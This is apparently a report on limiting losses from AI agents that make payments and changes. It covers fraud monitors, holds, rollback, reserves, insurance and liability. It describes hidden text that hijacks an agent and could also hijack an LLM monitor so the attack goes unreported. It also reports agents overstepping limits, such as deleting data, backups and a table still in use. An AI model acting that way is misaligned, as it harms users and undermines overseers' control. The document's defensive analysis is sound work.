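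Overall, the system approved 35% of fraudulent payments automatically and sent 1.03% of legitimate ones for review or rejection. It did better by value, flagging 83% of the $812,865 in fraudulent payments and letting about $141,000 through. Fraud was much more common in this test than in the example above, at roughly one payment in 170. If it were one in 10,000, with the same error rates, only about one in 160 flagged payments would be fraudulent.

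A dishonest seller can be harder to detect than a hijacked agent. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested detectors made by their company, Gordon AI, on 20 kinds of fraud in synthetic traffic based on real payments. The detectors, set to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, flagged 6.5% of them and did no better than chance on eight kinds of fraud. They caught only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller charged more than the quoted price. These overcharges ranged from 15% to 70%, but about one in seven honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote.

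Across all kinds of fraud, the detectors caught 44% of cases with a budget to review 10% of sessions, and 69% with a budget to review 20%. But the typical payment in the real data was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much. Srivastava and Paul conclude that people cannot check individual payments of this size and can only investigate an agent once it has accumulated enough suspicious behaviour to justify the cost. Individual review becomes affordable for payments above roughly $0.50.

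### Why ordinary agent behaviour can look like fraud

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that fraud models built on human behaviour become ineffective when agents initiate payments. Ogunsusi's model, for example, uses the time since the last purchase and whether the new one happens at night, but neither is much of a warning sign when the buyer is an agent that works around the clock.

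FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* adds that banks have no baseline yet for normal agent behaviour. The company sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in the problem, but Srivastava and Paul's results are consistent with this claim. Their detectors flagged only 11% of 37 sessions with suspiciously rapid payments, a rate not much higher than the 6.5% for honest sessions.

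Regular behaviour can also hide an attack. A hijacked agent may pay with the same timing and from the same computer as before, whereas a person under a scammer's influence might hesitate or log in from an unfamiliar place. But if an agent pays the same 12 suppliers every month, a payment to a thirteenth stands out. Monitoring should therefore work better for an agent with one narrow job than for a general assistant whose user asks for something different every day.

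Some monitors use a language model to read the agent's messages and judge whether its actions fit the task. OpenAI points out that hidden text that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor and stop it from reporting the attack. A monitor that receives only structured details, such as the payee and amount, is harder to hijack this way, but it has less information about what the user wanted.

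### Holding an action before it becomes final

Delay gives people time to discover a mistake while they can still cancel the action. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that banks should slow down risky payments, because delay could prevent more losses than perfect prediction. They report that some scammers who impersonate executives get their money within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. Lost money is also getting harder to recover. In a survey they cite, 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023.

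When a payment looks unusual, one remedy is for an employee to call the person who requested it, using a number already on file, and record the answer before releasing the money. This adds about three minutes, though full verification of a large payment may take 15 to 20.

The case for delay is plausible, but Jagtiani and colleagues do not test it directly. They cite a 2% fall in UK losses from authorised push payment fraud in 2024, after banks had invested in monitoring and intervention. Those losses rose again in 2025, so the earlier fall is weak evidence.

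A rough calculation shows how the benefit of a hold depends on the size of the payment. Suppose people discover half of the remaining undiscovered wrongful payments every six hours. A 24-hour hold would then stop 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94% of them. If one payment in 10,000 is wrongful and each is for $2,000, holding every payment saves an average of $0.19 per payment, and few customers would wait a day for that. For payments of $500,000, at the same rate of wrongful payments, the average saving is about $47 per payment.

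Holding only the payments that a monitor flags changes the result. With the monitor described earlier, one flagged payment in 106 is wrongful, so holding a flagged $2,000 payment saves about $18 on average. A flag can therefore justify delaying a payment even when the monitor is wrong too often to justify refusing it.

Such a hold, sometimes called a *cooling-off period*, suits actions that are seldom urgent but can do serious harm if wrongly approved. First payments to new payees, deletions and changes to account access usually fit this description. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions inconveniences customers very little, because few need their data deleted immediately. A hold works badly when the opportunity may disappear, as with the last seat on a flight. It also gives no protection if the only notice goes to an inbox that the agent manages.

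### Staged execution and a last confirmation

Software can also hold back part of a task while the agent carries on with the rest. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a system that keeps reversible changes, such as edits to a file, in a temporary buffer. It makes the changes permanent only after the operation has succeeded and passed an audit, and otherwise discards them. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, go through a separate process because discarding the buffer cannot undo them.

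*MemTX* (2026) applies staging to the beliefs behind an action. Suppose an agent records that a customer qualifies for a refund. The system treats this belief as tentative and blocks the refund until the agent has committed it, which includes checking for conflicts with what other agents have recorded. If the belief is found to be wrong before it is committed, the refund has not yet been paid. Reversible actions skip this check, so most of the work continues at normal speed.

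A person can also confirm an irreversible action just before it happens, which leaves less time for an approval to become outdated. The user study in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) suggests that people want such confirmations mainly for actions that they cannot reverse or that outsiders will see. Participants did not show the same demand for confirmation in the task that the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study cannot show whether irreversibility or visibility mattered more.

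### Restoring, voiding and compensating

An action that has taken effect can be undone in several ways. Restoring a saved state replaces a changed file or database with an earlier copy. Voiding a transaction cancels its effect under the system operator's rules, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. Some actions can't be truly reversed, and the best remedy is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one. For example, a company that has charged a customer twice can send a refund, but both charges stay on the record and the customer was without the money until the refund arrived.

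Compensating actions are central to the *saga pattern*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A database can normally treat several changes as one unit, so that either all happen or none do. This becomes impractical when a task takes hours or involves several companies. A saga divides the task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

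Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a rental car, and the traveller does not want the trip without one. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the cancellation fees are $40 and $75, the traveller loses $115. Fees known in advance can therefore be used to bound the loss, provided that every cancellation works and someone starts the process before the fees rise.

Companies may be reluctant to offer reversals. Chan and colleagues note that online shops would find it harder to predict demand if agents' orders were often undone. Customers could also abuse reversals. Srivastava and Paul expect that wherever chargebacks exist, the cheapest fraud will be for a user to keep the goods and claim that the agent bought them without permission.

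### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a record | Act alone |
| Restorable | A full saved copy and the authority to put it back | Editing a private file | Act, then tell the user |
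| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Cancelling a hotel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Help from another person or company, or unlimited effort | Changing who can use an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A company can restore a web page that its agent altered, but it cannot make visitors forget a confidential price list that appeared there for an hour. The classes also do not measure severity, because a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

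Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to classify 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original label and 67 indicated that the action was harder to undo.

An action's reversibility can depend on the setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting an email as fully reversible, closing a case as semi-reversible and moving funds as irreversible. The last rating fits many wire transfers but is too strict for a card payment, which a chargeback may reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats reversibility as a property determined by a task's tools before the task starts.

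In their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, let somebody else edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but erased the other person's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept both people's legitimate text when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

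They found the same problem in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that somebody had added later. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A company that wants to rely on an undo procedure therefore needs to test it in its own system, including with changes made after the mistake.

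Sorting actions this way did not reduce the number of approvals required. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded sessions without attacks, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires it before any action that changes data. In 29 sessions with successful attacks, their rules would have paused the harmful action every time, while the simple rule would have paused it 18 times. The difference of 11 came entirely from their rules treating web requests as a way to leak data.

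### What happened when researchers tested rollback

Rollback for agents is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Tallam says existing systems are further from supporting rollback than any other part of his design. If several agents change the same data, undoing one agent's work may also require changes to the others'.

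*Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes anything, so that the owner can restore it. The snapshot would not help if the agent deleted it too, as happened to the backups at PocketOS. *Parallax* cannot reverse emails or changes at other companies, and recommends human approval for those.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a system that also handles actions at other companies. It records every tool an agent uses. If a step fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs a compensating action for each completed step. The developer can specify the compensating actions, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise a language model chooses them.

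In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and the agent had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents failed in all three attempts, even with written instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng that plans compensating actions in advance, succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a more capable model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three times. They had rebuilt parts of SagaLLM because its published code did not run, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to SagaLLM.

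Rollback can also create extra work. In one test, researchers removed SagaLLM's usual limits and gave it a scheduling task in which a machine had permanently broken down. It kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. If each had been a real cancellation with a fee, the recovery could have cost far more than the original failure. Compensating actions therefore need their own limits.

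RAC did much better on customer-service tasks, with success rates of 97% for airlines, 100% for shops and 99% for telecoms. These figures include cases where the agent correctly declined to act. But if RAC cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no lasting effects. This assumption is wrong for an agent that can send email, because the most harmful actions often have no remedy.

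These tests also start from a visible failure, such as a rejected booking. A payment to a scammer usually succeeds, so no error message triggers the rollback. RAC can check for mistakes that a user has described in advance, but in most cases a person or a monitor would first have to discover that the payment was wrong.

### Does easy rollback make people careless?

If undoing mistakes is free, developers have less reason to prevent them and users have less reason to watch their agents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Chan and colleagues point out that the cost would shift to whoever operates the rollback system. They suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay a premium, a deductible or part of each loss. For example, a user who pays the first $50 of every reversal still has a reason to check what the agent is doing.

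Bhatia and Neuman are more concerned about developers. Confirmation requests annoy users, so a developer with a reliable undo system may let the agent guess more often. A deductible paid by users would not discourage this. Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, even if nobody lost anything. They compare this to how near misses are recorded in aviation.

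A possible problem with Chan and colleagues' proposal is that penalising every rollback could encourage developers to leave small mistakes uncorrected. They mention that aviation, by contrast, uses confidential reporting to make people more willing to report incidents. Recording all rollbacks, but penalising only agents with unusually many for the work they do, might avoid this problem.

Nobody has yet measured moral hazard from agent rollbacks, as Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge. The closest evidence comes from the UK's reimbursement rule, which does not seem to have made bank customers reckless. But those customers still had to go through a claims process. An automatic background rollback might affect behaviour more, particularly that of developers, whom the UK evaluation did not study.

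### When stopping an agent causes the loss

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cost money. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application is not completed, and to send only the documents the application requires. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds the permission and ends the task, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit.

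The monitor worked by the usual standards of computer security. Bhatia and Neuman object that a person in this position could have negotiated, complained or decided to hand over the data. They want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops, including what it has completed, what it can undo and what the user will lose.

They also propose attaching compensating actions to the credential that the agent passes on. The agency's agent never saw the user's original plan, so without them it would not know how to cancel a pending charge or release reserved money. This would help with the reversible steps but could not recover the deposit.

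Better preparation could avoid some of these losses. OpenAI recommends that agents set up a fallback before they begin. For example, if an agent arranging a meeting for five people stops after inviting two, a script prepared in advance would notify those two that the meeting may not happen. In the rental case, the assistant could ask for a list of required documents before paying, although a dishonest agency could still change the list afterwards.

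If the user decides, a dishonest agency could use the deposit as leverage by taking it first and demanding the bank history later, when the user would hate to lose the money. The user may also be asleep when the deadline arrives. In that case, stopping seems the better default, because the user agreed in advance to a limit on the deposit, whereas nobody can limit the harm a stranger might do with a complete bank history and a copy of the user's fingerprints.

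## Reserves, insurance and proof: who pays for the loss that remains

Suppose a company's hijacked agent wires $300,000 to a stranger, and nobody can get the money back. If the company's insurance has a $50,000 deductible, the company pays that amount and the insurer pays the other $250,000. The insurance limits the company's share, but the company and the insurer together still lose $300,000. If the insurer had required a hard limit of $20,000 a day on the agent's transfers before selling the policy, the stranger could have taken at most $20,000 that day.

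Escrow, collateral and liability rules move losses between parties, and some cap one party's share. They reduce the total loss only if they make somebody act differently, for example by giving an agent less authority. They can increase it through moral hazard if the party best placed to prevent a loss no longer pays for it.

### A reserve for every action

An insurer sets aside money, called a *reserve*, for claims it expects to pay. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies this to agents, using software that estimates a reserve for each risky action before it runs and deducts that reserve from a fixed budget. When an action's reserve exceeds what is left of the budget, the software replaces the action with a *safe default*.

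The software sorts actions into seven classes by their effect, whatever the tool is called:

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Viewing an order | The action itself |
| Adding data | Saving an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon | The action itself |
| Changing data | Updating an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Deleting a database table | Record the proposal |
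| Large payment | Refunding $500 | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person |

Actions in the first three classes need no reserve and always run. If an action fits several classes and one of them is a commitment to an outsider, it counts as that, because the company cannot cancel such a commitment alone. The line between small and large payments is fixed, so a company with a bigger budget cannot reclassify a large refund as small.

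For the other four classes, the reserve is an estimate of how much more the action could cost than its safe default, plus a safety margin. Suppose the budget is 1,000 and a $500 refund needs a reserve of 675. After that refund, 325 remains, so a person has to approve the next one like it. The software doesn't return the 675 to the budget even if the first refund turns out to be correct.

This gives a loss bound with a stated chance of failure. Let *α*ₛ be the largest acceptable probability that the reserve for action *s* is too small. If these probabilities add up to no more than *α*, then

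P(total extra loss never exceeds total reserves) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Total reserves cannot exceed the budget, so the extra loss stays within the budget with at least the same probability. With *α* at 5% and 100 actions, each reserve may be too small in at most one case in 2,000. Demonstrating this would take about 6,000 similar actions without a shortfall, by the rule of thumb used earlier for approvers. The guarantee does not limit the size of any shortfall.

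The budget is also only a number in the software. It can stop an agent, but it can't compensate anyone unless the company or an insurer has set aside an equal amount of money.

### What the refund simulation found

Chen tested the method on five simulated customer-service cases: an ordinary return, a suspicious refund without a return, a small goodwill coupon, an address change and a request to delete an account. The results show how much authority each budget released, with more weight on serious actions and larger amounts:

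| Rule | Share of authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 0.75 | $287 |
| Budget of at most 100 | 0.20 | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 0.40 | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 or more | 1.00 | $302 |

The smallest budgets cut the loss by 96%, but they let the agent use only a fifth of its authority. A budget of 400 looks like a better choice, since it let the agent use three times as much authority and added $39 of loss. The budget of 700 let the agent use about as much authority as the fixed cap on each action did, and it roughly halved the loss.

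The simulation also charges the company for refusing a legitimate request, because a customer who doesn't get a refund may shop elsewhere. Without this charge, the best policy would be to refuse everything. Chen had to choose the size of the charge. A company that loses customers easily would need a higher one, which would favour a larger budget.

The simulation cannot show how often a rare, very large loss would occur. It consists of five fixed cases with limited amounts, so even a million runs would produce only the losses Chen wrote into it. It would miss, for example, a fraud ring that exploits a weakness in the refund policy to defraud thousands of shops.

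### Split refunds and deleted tables

Classifying small payments as safe creates a loophole, because a large payment can be split into small ones. In one of Chen's stress tests, the software blocked a $500 refund because the required reserve of 675 exceeded the budget of 500. But it allowed ten $50 coupons, which also total $500, without requiring any reserve.

Chen closed the loophole by adding up the payments a shop makes to the same customer over a period. If *E* is the total in dollars, the reserve becomes

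1.5 × (*E* − 50), for *E* above 50.

For $500 this is 675, whether the agent pays the $500 as one refund or ten coupons. The software also has to price all the coupons together before issuing any, because otherwise it would issue the first few before the budget ran short.

A budget also doesn't establish whether an action is right. In a separate test, three AI models proposed changes to a database, and deleting a table needed a reserve of roughly 6,400. No run deleted the table with a budget of 6,250, but 53% did when the budget was raised to 6,500, enough to cover the reserve, and the mean loss rose from $227 to $947.

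The loss also depended on the model. In all five of Chen's live runs with a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted a table that was still in use, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. An insurer might therefore charge different premiums for different models, though five runs are far too few to set a price.

### Escrow and collateral

With *escrow*, a third party holds a payment until the work meets agreed conditions. This suits an agent that prepares a slide deck for a fee, because the customer can inspect the slides before the third party releases the fee. Escrow doesn't protect money that the agent needs to do the job. For example, a currency-trading agent has to receive the customer's dollars before anyone can check the trade.

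*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that includes insurance and *collateral*, an asset that the agent provider forfeits if the agent fails. In the paper's example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow. An underwriter agrees to bear the risk, charging Andy a $0.20 premium and requiring $1 of collateral from the provider. The agent receives Andy's $10 only after these steps.

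Suppose the agent sends the $10 to a thief, the policy covers all of it, and the underwriter keeps the collateral. Andy gets his $10 and his fee back:

| Party | Net loss |
|---|---|
| Andy | $0.20 |
| Agent provider | $1.00 |
| Underwriter | $8.80 |
| Total | $10.00 |

The arrangement has protected Andy without recovering anything from the thief. It might prevent later losses, because the provider now pays $1 for every such failure. Collateral of $10 would give the provider a stronger reason to be careful, but it would tie up as much money as customers entrust to the provider, and a small company may not have that much.

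The underwriter breaks even if 2.2% of jobs fail completely, since $0.20 is 2.2% of the $9 it pays after taking the collateral. At a failure rate of 5%, it would lose an average of $0.25 per job. It therefore has to know how often the agent fails, but an attacker can suddenly change that rate.

Andy may also turn down the insurance, but he must then sign a statement that he accepts the full risk. If he takes the insurance, it pays his loss up to the policy's limit. The standard also lets an assistant acting for Andy release the money with the underwriter's approval instead of his own. That seems reasonable when the policy covers the whole amount, but if the limit is lower, the underwriter would be approving a risk that partly falls on Andy.

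Somebody also has to decide whether the job succeeded. A bank receipt can show the exchange rate and the amount, but an evaluator would find it much harder to decide whether an agent had booked "a good hotel". Hua and colleagues leave non-financial losses to future versions.

### What insurers offered in 2026

Most business policies were written before AI agents existed and neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Insurers call this *silent cover*, and it leaves insurer and policyholder to argue about the wording after a loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. Several contributors work for insurers or a company that underwrites AI risks, so they have an interest in a larger market for explicit cover.

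Silent cover is now disappearing. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses haven't checked theirs. Since January 2026, a standard US form has let insurers exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*).

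Some exclusions go much further. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed London insurers a specimen clause that removes liability cover for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". The clause also applies when a policyholder fails to detect content that someone else made with AI. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to write an email that tricks an accountant into sending a client's money to the wrong account. If the client sues, the accountant could have no cover, even if the firm has never used AI.

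A cyber policy may not cover the loss either. Such policies usually assume that an intruder broke in, but in the PocketOS case described in Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, the company's own agent deleted the data with a valid credential. FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* makes the same point about mistaken payments. A hijacked agent is harder to classify, since there is an attacker but perhaps no break-in.

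A company cannot simply insure an agent as a member of staff. One property firm tried this and had to buy a special policy, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

Some insurers explicitly cover AI losses. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, offers up to $25 million per organisation and includes autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues found standalone AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. Additions to existing policies often pay much less. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of cover for an AI claim.

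These insurers want to know what the agent can do. Trout and colleagues list questions about whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much people supervise it, and who in the company is responsible for it. They also want repeated tests, because an annual questionnaire goes out of date quickly. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests models before covering them and declines to cover medical diagnosis and mental health uses.

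One check on Trout's list is whether staff know the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. Ruth's oven-buying agent has all three if it reads suppliers' emails, sees her accounts and makes payments. If she removed its ability to pay, a malicious email could no longer make it send money by itself.

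Requirements like this can reduce the total loss, and insurance has done so before. Trout and colleagues describe how US insurers pooled their malpractice claims involving anaesthesia. Researchers used the claims to develop safer practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. Learning from claims involving agents will be harder, because a claim can take a year or more to settle, and by then the company may be using a different model.

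### Why insurers limit what they pay

A policy limit allows an insurer to set a price even when nobody can name the largest possible loss. It doesn't make that price easy to calculate. Take the earlier illustrative distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* dollars is 100/*x*. Suppose a policy pays the part of each loss between $1 million and $50 million. Its average cost per incident is

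100 × ln(50) ≈ $391.

One incident in 10,000 reaches $1 million, so an insurer with records of 1,000 incidents has about a 90% chance of never having seen one that large. In that case, an estimate based only on its records would put the cost of covering such losses at zero.

Pooling normally makes losses easier to predict. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, totalling about $10 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%. A premium of $15,000 from each company would raise $15 million, enough to cover the claims in most years.

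Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that costs every one of them $1 million. Each company's risk and the insurer's average cost are the same as before, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would need to save its premiums for 67 years to cover that claim. Adding customers who use the same model increases the claim as fast as the premium income.

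Real risks lie between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of the business market. They also explain why a single flaw might not affect everyone. For example, developers may keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps during an outage, but not if the first model has already sent the money. So far, attacks that could spread across many companies' agents exist only as research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

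Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He was more worried about one model failing and producing thousands of claims at once.

Insurers respond by setting low coverage limits, and some exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. In the example above, a limit of $100,000 per company would reduce the insurer's payout in its worst year from $1 billion to $100 million, leaving the 1,000 companies to bear the other $900 million. Trout and colleagues expect the largest disasters to need other arrangements, such as a fund shared by AI developers or a government guarantee.

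### User, provider, merchant or bank

Without insurance, the loss from an agent's purchase may fall on any of four parties:

| Party | Why it might pay | What might limit its share |
|---|---|---|
| User | The law treats the purchase as authorised | A budget, or a refund scheme |
| Agent provider | It broke its contract or was careless | A liability cap in the contract |
| Merchant | The card issuer reverses the payment | The price of the order, plus any goods it cannot recover |
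| Bank or card issuer | A law or its own promise requires a refund | A maximum per claim |

Agency law separates two questions. The first is whether the merchant can hold the user to the purchase, which depends on the agent's actual or apparent authority. The second is whether the user can then recover the money from whoever acted for them, which with an AI agent means a claim against the provider.

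Suppose Ruth asks for a gas oven, and her agent buys a $2,000 electric one that the seller will not take back. If the provider's contract limits its liability to a year's subscription of $240, she loses at least $1,760. The provider might also deny fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that businesses will blame developers, and that developers will reply that the business set up the agent wrongly.

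American Express has offered to take on some of these losses. American Express announced "Agent Purchase Protection" on 14 April 2026, along with tools for developers of shopping agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, which described the protection as a future service, it will cover charges that result from an agent's error if:

- the cardholder is eligible and authorised the agent to make a purchase;
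- the agent is registered with American Express;
- the agent sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent.

Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would stand behind both the cardholder and the merchant when only the agent had made a mistake. This goes beyond the zero-liability policies of networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which cover only unauthorised payments. Verifiable Intent, the standard from Mastercard and Google, can record the limits the user signed but does not commit anyone to a refund.

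Ruth would have a stronger case if her recorded request said "gas oven" than if it said only "oven", because American Express could then see that the electric one was an error. The protection applies to charges, so it would not pay for the bread she couldn't sell while waiting for a replacement. Whether it covers charges made by an agent that an attacker has hijacked depends on what "agent error" includes.

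The conditions of American Express's protection could reduce losses as well as shift them, since developers have to register their agents and share what the customer asked for. The company is probably not risking much for now, because few people were using agents to shop when it announced the protection (Fortune, 2026).

### The records a dispute needs

Each of these arrangements depends on someone establishing what happened. Five records matter most:

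| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| What the principal asked for | Whether the agent misread the task |
| What the mandate allowed at the time | Whether the agent exceeded its limits |
| What the approver saw | Whether the description was accurate and complete |
| What the approver approved | Whether the approval covered this exact action |
| What the system executed | Whether the result matched, and what it cost |

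If one of these records is missing, the parties may be unable to tell whose mistake it was. For instance, a signed approval for $2,000 and a bank record of a $2,000 payment show that the payment matched the approval, but not whether the agent had told Ruth that the deposit was refundable.

Even all five records can miss a deception. Suppose a scammer's email persuades Ruth to pay her oven deposit into a new account. The records show that she asked for an oven, the mandate allowed deposits, the display showed the new account's number, she signed, and the bank paid that account. Her signature proves only that she approved the payment, and none of the records includes the email that deceived her.

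Companies need to keep the content that influenced the agent and the approver. Trout and colleagues point out that a web page containing hidden instructions may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. A saved hash can show that a copy of the page is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the page from the hash.

Chen's software shows how such evidence could get lost. It keeps a permanent record of each proposal's hash, the reserve, the decision and the result, for use in claims. The model's own messages go into a separate log that the company may delete or redact. If the company clears that log every month, it can still prove what the agent did months earlier, but not what the agent told the person who approved it. Keeping the whole log creates a privacy risk, because it may be full of private emails and account details.

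Insurers need similar records to apply their exclusions. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same request on the model alone to decide whether the model or the company's own software caused a loss. This requires the original request and the exact version of the model. Even then, the model may give a different answer the second time, so the test would often be inconclusive.

A company may also prefer not to know what went wrong. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that investigators' findings sometimes stay hidden because they could help someone sue the policyholder. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and make it safer to report smaller ones.

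### The AI AGENT Act

US lawmakers have begun to consider rules on such records. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it that month.

The bill would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records in real time. A provider that hid a cheaper oven because its seller paid no commission could be in breach. The FTC could seek civil penalties or remove the provider from the register, but neither step would by itself repay the customer.

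Agents would also access a platform through a separate interface instead of their owner's login, which many use today. This should make it easier to tell afterwards whether the agent or its owner placed an order.

The bill does not settle who pays. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers would share losses when an authenticated agent acts without authority. If Congress passed it in this form, Ruth would have better evidence that her agent had bought the wrong oven, but to get her $2,000 back she would still depend on existing law, her contract with the provider and her card company's promises.
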